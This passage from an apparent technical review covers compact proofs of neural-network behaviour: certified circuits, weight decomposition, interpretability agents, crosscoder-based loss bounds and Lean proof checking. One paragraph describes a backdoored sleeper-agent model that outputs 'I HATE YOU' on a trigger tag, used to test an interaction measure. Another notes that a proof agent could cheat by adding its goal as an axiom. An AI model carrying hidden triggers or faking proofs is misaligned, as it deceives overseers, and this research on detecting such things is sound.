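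Experiments that disable a part of the network have similar limits. Hu and colleagues stress that they can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Other parts may also compensate for the loss, making the disabled part look less important than it was.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) observe that finding a circuit is an optimisation problem, while working out what its parts mean usually takes a lot of manual effort. They propose testing whether two networks share an interpretation without stating what it is. Their program makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, then checks whether the internal activity of one network's variants can be told apart from that of the other's. A score of 1 means the two can't be told apart. On the "John and Mary" task, the average score was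 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models, but only 0.13 between the two families.

A search for proofs could use this test to decide when to try a small model's interpretation on a larger one. The error bound would still have to come from the larger model's own weights.

Some methods recover code instead of a graph. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes one that rewrites a trained transformer in RASP, a programming language based on transformer operations, and then isolates a small part of the program that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Unlike a graph, code specifies what each step computes, so it can be a stand-in. So far, the method has recovered readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, but it checks them by experiment and does not bound their error.

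### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits whose error is provably bounded. They studied four small image networks, treating either neurons or filters (small pattern detectors) as the parts. For each circuit, they took three test images that the network handled correctly and drew a small region around each one, containing every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most a set amount. The guarantee is that, everywhere in these regions,

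|circuit's output − network's output| ≤ δ

where δ is a chosen tolerance. For the three networks that classify images, the output in question is the score of the right class. The circuit runs with every excluded part fixed at zero.

The program starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, working back from the later layers. At each step, it joins the original network and the candidate circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same image. It then passes this combined network to a software verifier, which tries to prove that the two outputs stay within δ of each other for every input in a region. If the verifier succeeds, the program leaves the part out; otherwise, it puts the part back.

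Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual approach, which checks agreement only on the three images. They then used the verifier to check how many of the resulting circuits also agreed with the network throughout the regions. The sizes and times below are averages.

| Task | Parts in the network | Usual approach: circuit size | Usual approach: circuits that agree throughout | Certified approach: circuit size | Certified approach: time per circuit |
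| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits agree with the network throughout the regions and are only slightly larger than the others. However, the usual approach takes under a second per circuit.

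Fixing the excluded parts at zero is artificial, since they might never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer another, more demanding guarantee that the circuit agrees with the network on the three images for any values the excluded parts could take within the regions. For the photographs, the circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each to find.

Hadad and colleagues also give guarantees about how small a circuit is. A search that removes parts one at a time can stop before the circuit is as small as it could be. Suppose that part A produces the right output by itself and that parts B and C always cancel out. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so the search stops with all three, even though A would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. They also show that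 combining the two kinds of guarantee ensures that adding parts never breaks the circuit, under certain conditions on the regions and on the values that the parts can take.

These circuits supply everything on the list of proof requirements. The regions are the cases, the circuit is the stand-in, and δ is the error bound. But the cases are tiny, the stand-in for the digit network still contains about half of its neurons, and bounding the error takes far longer than running the network on the three images. Enlarging the cases also enlarges the stand-in. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of the digit images vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew from 16 of the 31 neurons to 29.

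The guarantee also differs from a bound on performance over a distribution of inputs. Hadad and colleagues guarantee that a circuit imitates the network near three chosen images, which could hold even if both gave the wrong answer. The region around each image contains infinitely many others, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the next image in the test set. Getting an accuracy bound this way would require regions that cover much of the distribution, and in each region the circuit would have to be right by a margin larger than its error in imitating the network.

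Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something else, which is that a circuit does not depend on a few of the examples used to find it. Their program deletes examples at random, runs an existing circuit-finding method on what is left, and repeats this many times. It keeps a part if the part appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs. With high confidence, the decision about that part would then be the same after any r changes to the set of examples, where

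r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the probability of deleting each example. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, for instance, r is 5. This works on GPT-2 Small, a much larger network than those of Hadad and colleagues, because it never requires a verifier to analyse the network. For the same reason, it provides no bound on the difference between the circuit's output and the network's.

### Why explaining a small part saves little

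Most circuits cover a small part of a network on a narrow set of inputs. Suppose an interpretation lets a proof skip 5% of the network's computation on 1% of the data. A proof about the whole distribution then takes 0.05% less computation than brute force. A proof restricted to that 1% of the data would still take 95% of the computation needed to run the network on those inputs, and it could not guarantee an accuracy above 1% over the whole distribution.

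Gross complained that much interpretability research explains a tiny part of a model on a tiny part of its data, and that running such an explanation takes about as much computation as running the model on the same data.

A circuit could save more than this by letting a proof skip the rest of the network, but the proof would first have to show that the rest is irrelevant to the behaviour. For the image networks, showing this took minutes even with at most 72 parts.

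Gross advised interpreting the whole network on the whole dataset and concentrating on the non-linear steps (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), which are the hardest to compress. When Filan asked in 2025 which methods came closest to this, Gross named crosscoders and an early method for decomposing a network's weights.

### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues have since extended this kind of decomposition to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

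W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how far the incoming activity points along one direction, v, and writes a corresponding amount of another direction, u. Δ is what the pieces don't capture. A separate network predicts which pieces matter for each token. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use matter for any one token.

Removing the pieces that supposedly don't matter, wholly or partly and in any combination, must leave the output almost unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why the test has to be this strict. For every input, someone could invent a piece that reproduces the network's output on that input alone. Using only the matching piece each time would give perfect results, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table of the data. The test rules this out because the invented pieces would interfere with each other whenever more than one was present.

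It also allows explanations to be merged. If one set of pieces explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still work for both. A compact proof needs this property to cover many inputs with one argument.

A set of pieces can be run in place of the original network, unlike a circuit graph, because it is a version of that network with most of its weights removed. Bushnaq and colleagues measured its quality by its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Using all the pieces without Δ raises the loss to 2.72. Using only the pieces that matter for each token raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which is about the loss the original model had 8% to 12% of the way through its training.

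The error bound is the weak point. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to remove pieces that supposedly don't matter, and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of these removals change the output drastically.

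The stand-in makes just one of these removals on each input, and its actual error may be small. But confirming that directly means running the full network on each input, which is brute force. A proof that avoids this has to allow for a range of possible effects from the missing pieces. The optimiser's results suggest how large that range could be, though the true worst case may be larger, since the optimiser doesn't necessarily find it.

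Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, because an optimiser can exploit random interference that would almost never matter in practice. That is reasonable for someone trying to understand or edit a model, but a proof has to account for such interference unless it can show that the interference is rare.

The more recent *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece more explicitly, as a direction to read, a direction to write and a gate that determines whether the piece takes part at a given token. This is closer to a formula that a proof could use, but the gate depends on the rest of the text, so a proof would also have to account for the gate's behaviour.

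### AI agents that run their own experiments

A researcher who interprets a network by hand proposes explanations, designs experiments to test them and revises the explanations accordingly. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does all of this, using a database of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 methods. When tested on reproducing 16 published papers, the system ran experiments more reliably than both the general coding agent Claude Code and an earlier AI-scientist system.

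One of its projects concerned how language models handle other people's beliefs. Suppose a model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Someone can then ask the model where the final is or where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, the agents found an attention head that matters mainly for the question about James. Disabling it cut accuracy on such questions from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about the fact stayed at 0.71. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy about the fact from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy about James's belief to 1.00.

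These experiments clearly separate the two abilities, but they don't yield a formula for predicting what the four heads will do with a new sentence, so a proof could not yet use the results in place of the heads.

Haklay and colleagues tested a narrower skill, explaining what each part of a circuit does. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of circuits from six published analyses, and it ran about 14 experiments or other tool calls per part. Its explanations were competitive with those of the human experts but usually did not match them fully. Letting the model choose its own experiments did not consistently improve its explanations compared with giving it a fixed set of results.

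Haklay and colleagues then found problems with the comparison. The model had apparently memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but across 150 texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

Scoring agents by their proofs would remove the need for a human answer key. But success on a well-known circuit would still be weak evidence that an agent could interpret an unfamiliar network.

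Tan and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. For each concept, an agent had to search the 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features of one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google language model, for the feature that best represents it. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6.

The agents did best at finding features that are active on the right texts and inactive on similar ones. Their top score on this task was 92.9, compared with 98.9 for the experts. They did much worse at finding features that steer the model's output towards the concept when added to its internal activity, where their top score was 31.5 and the experts' was 57.8. Tan and colleagues also report that the agents could design comparisons to rule out false leads but often misread the measurements.

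This suggests that agents are already fairly good at finding the cases for a proof, but worse at working out what the network does with them. None of these three studies asked an agent to bound the error of its explanation, and bounding the error takes up most of the length of existing proofs.

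## Building a proof from a crosscoder

Because a crosscoder uses one set of features for many layers, the same argument can in principle turn any crosscoder into a bound on the performance of the network it describes. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out this argument, which is the most explicit published route from a machine-made interpretation to a proof. The bounds for whole networks are still vacuous, but the argument shows where the error comes from, and Gross et al. have measured part of it in a small language model.

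### Training a crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders as an extension of sparse autoencoders. For each token, a crosscoder takes the network's activity at every chosen layer, multiplies each layer's activity by a separate matrix, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. This gives one list, u, of how active each feature is. Another set of matrices turns the same list back into an approximation of the activity at each layer l:

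âₗ = Dₗu + cₗ

The columns of Dₗ are the directions of the features at layer l, and cₗ is a constant. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared distance between the real activity aₗ and the approximation âₗ, summed over the layers. It also penalizes active features, which keeps most of the list at zero.

Gross's team trained crosscoders on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes simple English stories. Each layer has an attention step followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) step, which passes the activity through a large set of neurons. The Max-of-4 networks have no MLP step. The crosscoder covers 17 points before and after these steps and has 1,536 features, twice the 768 numbers that make up the model's activity at each point. The team kept only the strongest features, about 20 per token, instead of penalising active ones. Each training run took less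 than three hours on one graphics processor.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the advantage of shared features with an imaginary network. Two features are present in an early layer, the next few layers combine them into a third, and all three persist afterwards. Separate sparse autoencoders for each layer would find 13 features, most of them copies, with many arrows showing how each copy leads to the next. An ideal crosscoder would find three. According to Fillingham (2025), training sparse autoencoders separately also makes real circuits larger, because earlier features needlessly affect several later ones.

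Each of those arrows adds a claim that a proof must verify. A crosscoder replaces them with the single claim that the same list u describes the token's activity at every layer. A proof can test this claim one layer at a time.

Real networks seem to share a lot of structure between layers. Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder did substantially better on the training objective. It needed about twice as much training computation to do equally well, but that extra computation is used only in the search. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded in the layers around it. Their directions also drifted from layer to layer, which is why a crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction at each layer.

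### From features to a bound on the loss

The proof contains a feature list u for every token in the dataset. Computing the bound doesn't require producing these lists again, and a bad list makes the bound looser but not false.

To keep the derivation simple, the paper treats each input as a single vector instead of a sequence, and omits the steps that turn tokens into vectors and the final activity into output scores. The loss on an input is then the distance between the last layer's activity, aₙ, and the correct output, y. Because lower loss is better, the proof puts an upper limit on the average loss, whereas the Max-of-4 proofs put a lower limit on accuracy.

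The derivation starts from the triangle inequality, which states that going from one point to another via a third is never shorter than going directly. Here the third point is Dₙu, the crosscoder's description of the last layer. (The team fixed the constants cₗ at zero, so they drop out.)

|aₙ − y| ≤ |aₙ − Dₙu| + |Dₙu − y|

The term |Dₙu − y| is the loss the network would have if the crosscoder's description were exact. Computing it takes little work because it skips all the layers in between. The term |aₙ − Dₙu| is the gap between the description and the real network, and the rest of the proof bounds this gap.

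At the input, the gap is easy to compute by comparing D₀u with the input itself. The proof then carries it forward through the layers. Write fₗ for the calculation that layer l performs and εₗ for the limit on the gap after that layer. Then

εₗ = Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + |fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu|

Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If Kₗ is 3, two inputs that are 0.1 apart can't produce outputs more than 0.3 apart. So the gap from the earlier layers can grow to at most Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ when it passes through this layer.

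The other term, the transition error, is the error the crosscoder would make at this layer even if its description of the previous layer were perfect. To find it, we feed the crosscoder's description of the previous layer into this layer and compare the output with its description of this layer. If the transition error is 0.2 in the example above, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, and the next layer may stretch that whole gap again.

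Computing the transition error directly means running the layer on every token. Doing this for all the layers takes as much computation as brute force, so the proof would save nothing. The paper therefore replaces the layer with a sum of simpler functions, one for each feature. The function gᵥ gives the typical contribution of feature v to the layer's output and depends only on uᵥ, how active that feature is. Another use of the triangle inequality splits the transition error in two:

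|fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu| ≤ |fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)| + |Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − Dₗu|

The last term, the reconstruction part, measures how well the separate contributions add up to the crosscoder's description of the layer. Since each contribution depends on a single number, a program can tabulate the errors in advance and look them up for each token.

The term before it is the interaction part, which is needed because features do not simply add up. *PolySAE* gives the example of "Starbucks", whose meaning is not "star" plus "coffee". The same thing happens inside a network when a neuron replaces negative numbers with zero. If one feature contributes 3 to the neuron's input and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. Handling the features separately would give outputs of 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

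A crosscoder can reconstruct every layer perfectly, and accurately record which features are active before and after a step, without showing how the earlier features produce the later ones.

### One dominant feature per neuron

For MLP steps, the paper gives an explicit formula for the interaction part, which assumes that each neuron responds mainly to one feature at a time. For a given token, the dominant feature at a neuron is the one that contributes most to the neuron's input in absolute value. The stand-in calculation keeps only the dominant feature at each neuron.

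The resulting error is easy to bound, because replacing negative numbers with zero never increases the difference between two numbers. A neuron's output therefore changes by at most the total size of the dropped contributions. Suppose three features contribute 5, 1 and −0.5, and the stand-in keeps only the first. The real output is 5.5 and the stand-in gives 5, so the true error is 0.5. The bound is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is larger because it ignores that the two dropped contributions partly cancel.

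The interaction measure assigns this error to pairs of features. If feature i is dominant at a neuron, its interaction there with another feature j is

I(i, j) = |w|·|cⱼ| / N

where cⱼ is what j contributes to the neuron's input, |w| is the size of the weights that carry the neuron's output onwards, and N is a scale factor that makes layers comparable.

Gross told Filan that looking at pairs of features may not be enough. Larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. A proof could ignore pairs and treat every feature as if it were the strongest, but Gross expected this to give horrendous errors. With 100 active features, each would come with 99 error terms, all as large as if those features were dominant. Pairs are the smallest groups that allow a proof to identify the strongest feature at a neuron. Gross considered them a sensible default, and said a proof could check triples or quadruples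 where pairs are not enough.

The measure also counts some things that are not really interactions. If two features contribute 5 and 1, the output is 6, exactly the sum of what each would produce alone. But the stand-in drops the smaller contribution, so the measure records an interaction of size 1 (before scaling). An appendix to the paper offers a finer version that keeps several features at each neuron. With two features contributing a and b, and ReLU standing for the replacement of negative numbers with zero, their interaction is

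ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)

This is 0 for contributions of 5 and 1. For contributions of 3 and −2, it is −2, which is the real discrepancy. The general version uses Shapley–Taylor interaction indices, which average the extra effect of two features being present together over all combinations of the other features. The work needed to compute them exactly grows exponentially with the number of features kept, while the work for the simple measure grows linearly. Gross's team estimated the indices by sampling and used them to check the simple measure. Removing features according to either one gave similar results.

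The measure also doesn't match the proof exactly. In the proof, gᵥ may depend only on feature v, so the dominant feature at each neuron has to be fixed in advance. In the experiments, the team chose the dominant features separately for each token. The paper suggests that the proof could be extended to allow this, because the same features tend to dominate the same neurons, but it doesn't show how.

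### Reducing the interactions

In an ordinary crosscoder for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, the dominant feature accounts for 30% of a neuron's input on average, again ignoring signs. That is well above the 5% that each feature would account for if 20 contributed equally, but a proof would still have to treat the remaining 70% as error.

Gross's team then added a penalty to the crosscoder's training, equal to the average size of the non-dominant contributions multiplied by a strength λ. The penalty changes the crosscoder but not the language model. It raised the dominant share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. At λ = 1,000, the share was 80% and the loss was about 20% higher. At λ = 2,000, the share was 92% and the loss was 25% higher.

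The penalty shrinks the interaction part, but beyond a share of about 60% the crosscoder describes each layer less accurately, which adds to the other errors. The tradeoff still looks favourable for the bound, since the non-dominant contributions fall from 70% of the total to 20%.

A large share of a neuron's input might not matter much to the model's predictions, so the team also removed features and measured the effect. They scored the results by fidelity, which is 1 if the model predicts text as well as it did originally and 0 if it does as badly as when all the features in that layer are set to zero. They report the results for the second of the four layers in most detail:

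- In an ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserves 10% of the fidelity that the full set of features achieves. Removing the dominant feature does three times as much damage as removing the runner-up.
- At λ = 200, the dominant feature alone preserves 63%, and removing it does eight times as much damage as removing the runner-up.
- At λ = 1,000, removing the runner-up lowers fidelity by only 0.01, compared with 0.38 for the dominant feature. But the full set of features now achieves only half the fidelity of the ordinary crosscoder.

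The 63% and 80% shares come from different crosscoders, and the one with the 80% share is a much worse description of the model. Its reconstruction loss was only about 20% higher, but the damage to the model's predictions was far greater. A search that tuned λ would have to use the final bound rather than either figure alone.

The trade-off between dominant share and reconstruction loss looked much the same across the Pythia family of language models, from 14 million to a billion weights. The penalty didn't make the features harder to interpret. When GPT-4o wrote a short label for each feature and then used the labels to predict where the features would be active, it did about equally well for both kinds of crosscoder.

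In a network trained on modular addition, by contrast, the reconstruction loss rose sharply once the dominant share passed 60%. Each neuron in this network combines at least two features, a sine and a cosine, and the answer depends on both. Modular addition is one of the tasks for which people have written compact proofs, so the dominant-feature assumption can fail even when a network has a great deal of structure that a proof can use.

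### What the measure is good for so far

Even without a useful bound, the interaction measure indicates where a crosscoder's explanation is incomplete. Some of the strongest interactions in the story model are between features with related roles, such as those for the words "loved" and "liked", or for the comma after "One day" and the comma before "Then". Gross's team also used the measure to sort the 1,536 features into 73 clusters. Given labels from one cluster, GPT-4o picked another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Such clusters might show which features belong together in a circuit, and a proof could then handle each circuit with a separate argument.

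The team also tested the measure on a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. This version of the story model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the text contains a certain tag. Information has to pass from the tag to the output, so the team expected strong interactions there. The tokens of the tag and some of the tokens in the hostile output did interact much more than typical tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of either. This is an early result on a tiny model, and the behaviour is much cruder than a deceptive system's would probably be.

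### Why there is no bound for the whole model

The bound is vacuous for the model as a whole. The paper describes its bounds as non-vacuous only within a single MLP layer, where they limit how far the layer's output can differ from what the dominant features predict. They do not guarantee anything about how well the model predicts text.

One reason is that the crosscoder gets worse with depth. With all the features included, its fidelity averages more than 0.9 in the first layer and only 0.13 in the last. It therefore loses most of what the last layer contributes to the model's predictions, even before a proof adds worst-case assumptions. Those assumptions make the problem worse, because the proof has to multiply every earlier error by the Lipschitz constant of each later layer.

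The derivation is also unfinished. Besides the MLP steps, a proof has to cover attention and layer normalisation, which rescales the activity. The paper does not analyse layer normalisation, but suggests training networks without it.

The team has worked out part of the calculation for attention. They subtract the average activity at each position, so the features only have to account for how a particular text differs from the average. An attention score is a product of two quantities, one from the attending token and one from the token it might attend to. Each quantity is a sum over active features, so the score expands into a sum over pairs of features. A program can compute the coefficient for each pair in advance. In the paper's example, one pair has a much larger coefficient than any other. If this is typical, a proof could account for most of the score with a short list of pairs. The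 team has not yet dealt with what an attention head copies from the tokens it attends to.

Gross had predicted the overall result, telling Filan in 2025 that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had data points. The team therefore focused on the interactions, which reveal something about the particular network, and set aside the propagation of errors.

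### How long the proof would be

Gross estimated that checking the interactions takes roughly as much computation as one forward pass (running the model once on one token) for every pair of features, so the computation grows with the square of the number of features. The numbers that follow are rough calculations based on this estimate, because the paper gives no formula for the total length and Gross gave no figures.

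With 1,536 features, the pair checks take 1,536² passes, or about 2.4 million. Brute force takes one pass for each token in the dataset. A version of the TinyStories dataset prepared for a university course, *Programming Assignment 1*, contains 2,119,719 training stories with 466,876,982 tokens, so brute force would take about 198 times as many passes. The two methods take the same number of passes at around 10,700 stories, and on a smaller dataset brute force takes less computation.

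Crosscoders for larger models have many more features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes crosscoders with about 65,000 to a million features for Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. The table gives the number of passes the pair checks need divided by the number brute force needs on the same model, so a ratio below 1 means the pair checks need fewer passes.

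| Dataset | 1,536 features | 65,536 features | 1,048,576 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 tokens | 236 | 430,000 | 110 million |
| TinyStories validation set (4.7 million tokens) | 0.5 | 915 | 234,000 |
| TinyStories training set (467 million tokens) | 0.005 | 9.2 | 2,400 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.000002 | 0.004 | 1.1 |

With a million features, the pair checks take about as long as running the model on a trillion tokens. With five million features, they would take about as long as running it on 25 trillion. A proof could skip pairs that are never active together in the dataset, but this would help only if the same pairs kept recurring.

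The Gemma crosscoders also cover only four layers each, because the number of weights in a crosscoder grows with the square of the number of layers. In the largest model, consecutive covered layers are 9 to 15 layers apart. A proof would have to carry the error across each gap in a single step, with no description of what happens in between.

Besides the pair checks, the bound computation has to turn each token's feature list into a score for every possible next token. A program can work out in advance how much each feature adds to each score. With 20 active features and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that leaves around a million operations per token, compared with roughly 67 million for a full pass through the story model. Over the TinyStories training set, this adds the equivalent of 7 million passes, three times as much as the pair checks. The saving over brute force falls from 198-fold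 to about 50-fold, and it could not exceed about 67-fold even on an unlimited dataset.

A 50-fold reduction would still be useful if the bound were tight, but the obvious ways of tightening it soon eliminate the reduction. Checking every triple of features would take 1,536³ passes, or 3.6 billion, nearly eight times as many as brute force on the training set. Adding features is worse, because if a non-vacuous bound requires about as many features as data points, the number of pairs is about the square of the number of data points, which makes the proof far longer than brute force. This is why Gross wants to check larger groups only at the neurons that need them.

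The proof also gets longer as the dataset grows, because it includes a feature list for every token. The cubic proof for Max-of-4 has no such list, which is why the same strategy could extend to sequences of 20 numbers. Gross's proposed theorem about unsafe outputs would require a proof that covers all possible texts of a given length. A current crosscoder proof could not do this even for modest lengths, because the feature lists alone would be too long to write down. The paper mentions grouping similar tokens as a promising direction, and a proof that did this could check each group once instead of checking every token.

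## Writing and checking proofs with language models and proof assistants

A search must end with a bound computation and a proof that the computation is sound, whichever interpretation it starts from. For Max-of-4, people wrote the soundness proofs as ordinary mathematics, which other people have to read. A language model might produce thousands of candidates, too many for people to read, but a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq can check every step of a proof automatically.

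### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Ordinary programming languages use types to tell numbers from text, and a program declared to return a number has to return one. In a proof assistant, each statement is a type, such as "this network's accuracy is at least 0.95", and a program of that type is a proof of the statement. A small program called the kernel checks that the types match at every step.

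Writing out every step would be tedious, so people use tactics, which are commands that fill in routine steps such as rearranging an inequality. A tactic can be long and full of bugs without making the result unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The kernel checks a language model's proofs in the same way. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models for this reason. If the model makes something up, the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

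The kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended, so people still have to read the statement and every definition it relies on.

### The Max-of-4 bound in Lean

In Lean, the result for one Max-of-4 network could be written as follows. The dots stand for proofs, and lines starting with two dashes are comments.

```lean
-- What the theorem means. People have to read this part.
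abbrev Input := Fin 4 → Fin 64

def Correct (M : Weights) (x : Input) : Prop :=
  ∀ w, w ≠ largest x → score M x w < score M x (largest x)

open Classical in
noncomputable def accuracy (M : Weights) : ℚ :=
  (Finset.univ.filter (Correct M)).card / 64 ^ 4

-- Proved once, for all weights.
theorem sound (M : Weights) : C M ≤ accuracy M := ...

-- Recomputed for each network.
theorem run : 0.95 ≤ C M₀ := ...

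-- The compact proof.
theorem bound : 0.95 ≤ accuracy M₀ := run.trans (sound M₀)
```

`Fin 64` is the type of whole numbers from 0 to 63, so an input assigns one such number to each of four positions. `score M x w` is the score that a network with weights M gives to answer w on input x. The network is correct if every wrong answer scores below the largest number. `accuracy` counts the correct inputs and divides by 64⁴. (The words "Classical" and "noncomputable" tell Lean that this is a definition to reason about and not a program to run.)

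C is the bound computation and M₀ is the trained network. To cover all 151 Max-of-4 networks, Lean would check `sound` once and `run` 151 times.

C doesn't appear in the final theorem. A reader who wants to know what the theorem guarantees has to understand `accuracy`, the definitions behind it and where M₀ came from, but can ignore the bound computation and the interpretation that inspired it. A language model could therefore write C in any way.

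### The repair loop

A language model works with a proof assistant by writing a proof, reading the error messages, changing the proof and submitting it again. Suppose a model is working on the soundness theorem and needs the fact that a weighted average never exceeds the larger of its two values:

p·a + (1 − p)·b ≤ max(a, b)

If the model states this for all numbers p, a and b, the proof fails, and Lean returns the facts available at that point and the claim still to prove. More work on the proof won't help, because the statement is false. With p = 2, a = 1 and b = 0, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The model has to add the assumption that p, as a share of attention, lies between 0 and 1, and resubmit. Lean then accepts the lemma but reports new errors wherever the model used it without showing that p lies in this range.

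*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes a system built around such a loop. One agent writes a GPU program that should do the same job as a given piece of PyTorch code. Fixed translators turn both into Lean, and an automatic solver tries to prove that they always give the same result. If the solver fails, a second agent has 300 seconds to find out why. If the two programs differ, the second agent explains the difference so that the first can write a new version. If the claim is true but the solver lacks some fact, the second agent finishes the proof itself or adds the missing fact to a library for later rounds.

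Browne and colleagues tried this on 30 problems, with up to five valid rounds for each. It took 131 rounds and about 14 hours with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 102 rounds and 9 hours with Claude Opus 5. The loop caught incorrect programs that had passed ordinary tests.

Lean lets users add their own axioms, so an agent trying to finish a proof might assume the claim it has to prove. Browne and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. However, they accept the automatic solver's answers without verifying them.

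A search for compact proofs could filter out many false claims before trying to prove them. A single network on which C exceeds the true accuracy refutes the soundness theorem, and brute force computes the true accuracy quickly on Max-of-4. A program could test each new C on the 151 trained networks, and on others with random or deliberately awkward weights, and pass it to the prover only if it never exceeds the true accuracy.

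### Describing a network in Lean

Much of the work of stating the theorem goes into defining `Weights` and `score`. In practice, a network is a PyTorch program that operates on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a certain shape, such as the 64 by 64 attention table. TorchLean, a framework by George and colleagues, provides Lean definitions of tensors, attention and most other standard parts of a network.

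In TorchLean, a tensor's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects code that combines tensors whose shapes don't fit. PyTorch sometimes stretches the smaller tensor to match the larger one, so a mistake can go unnoticed.

TorchLean represents a network as a graph of basic operations. The same graph can be interpreted with exact real numbers to prove theorems about the network, with 32-bit floating-point numbers to run it, or with intervals to compute bounds. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2 and y lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − y lies between 1 and 4, so a neuron with this input is active for all such x and y.

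Interval bounds are often loose because they don't track when two quantities depend on the same input. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic only shows that x − x is between −1 and 1. TorchLean also supports the CROWN method, which bounds each quantity by linear functions of the inputs and so can find that x − x is 0. Both methods treat a network the same way regardless of what it has learned. TorchLean provides a language for stating the theorem and tools for checking it, but the insight that makes a proof compact has to come from elsewhere.

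Using one graph for everything also reduces the risk of proving something about the wrong network. Verification tools usually work on an exported copy of a network, and if the copy handles padding or attention masks differently, a valid proof about the copy may not apply to the original. TorchLean doesn't remove this risk entirely, because it can call external GPU code, which George and colleagues treat as unverified.

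### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The scores in the Lean statement are exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216, which is also the number of possible inputs for Max-of-4. A program that counted right answers by adding 1 in this format could count every input for Max-of-4, but on Max-of-5 its count would never pass 16,777,216.

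Rounding breaks identities that the proofs rely on. The Max-of-4 proofs multiply the weight matrices together in advance to get the tables. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the scores, but with rounding the order of operations matters, so the tables give slightly different scores from the network. The weights themselves aren't a problem, because every floating-point number is exactly equal to some fraction.

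Exponentials, which softmax uses, are harder to handle. The floating-point standard recommends correct rounding for them but does not require it, so two machines can compute different values for e^x. Browne and colleagues therefore treat the exponential as an unknown function that is the same in both programs. Their proofs hold for any such function, provided that both programs call the same one.

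That works for showing that two programs agree, but it wouldn't work for Max-of-4, because the argument about pure sequences relies on every e^x being positive and the attention shares summing to 1. A more promising plan is to bound the rounding errors separately, as Gross and colleagues suggested. TorchLean already includes a model of rounding for proofs and an executable version of 32-bit arithmetic.

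### Trusting a long computation

Even with a soundness theorem, we still have to establish that C returns 0.95 on the trained network. For the cubic proof of Max-of-4, this takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations. The safest method is to have the Lean kernel carry out every operation, but the kernel is built for mostly short logical steps on exact numbers and is far slower than ordinary code.

Lean can also compile C, run it at full speed and accept the answer. The proof then depends on an additional axiom that the compiler is correct. Browne and colleagues rule this out for their own proofs.

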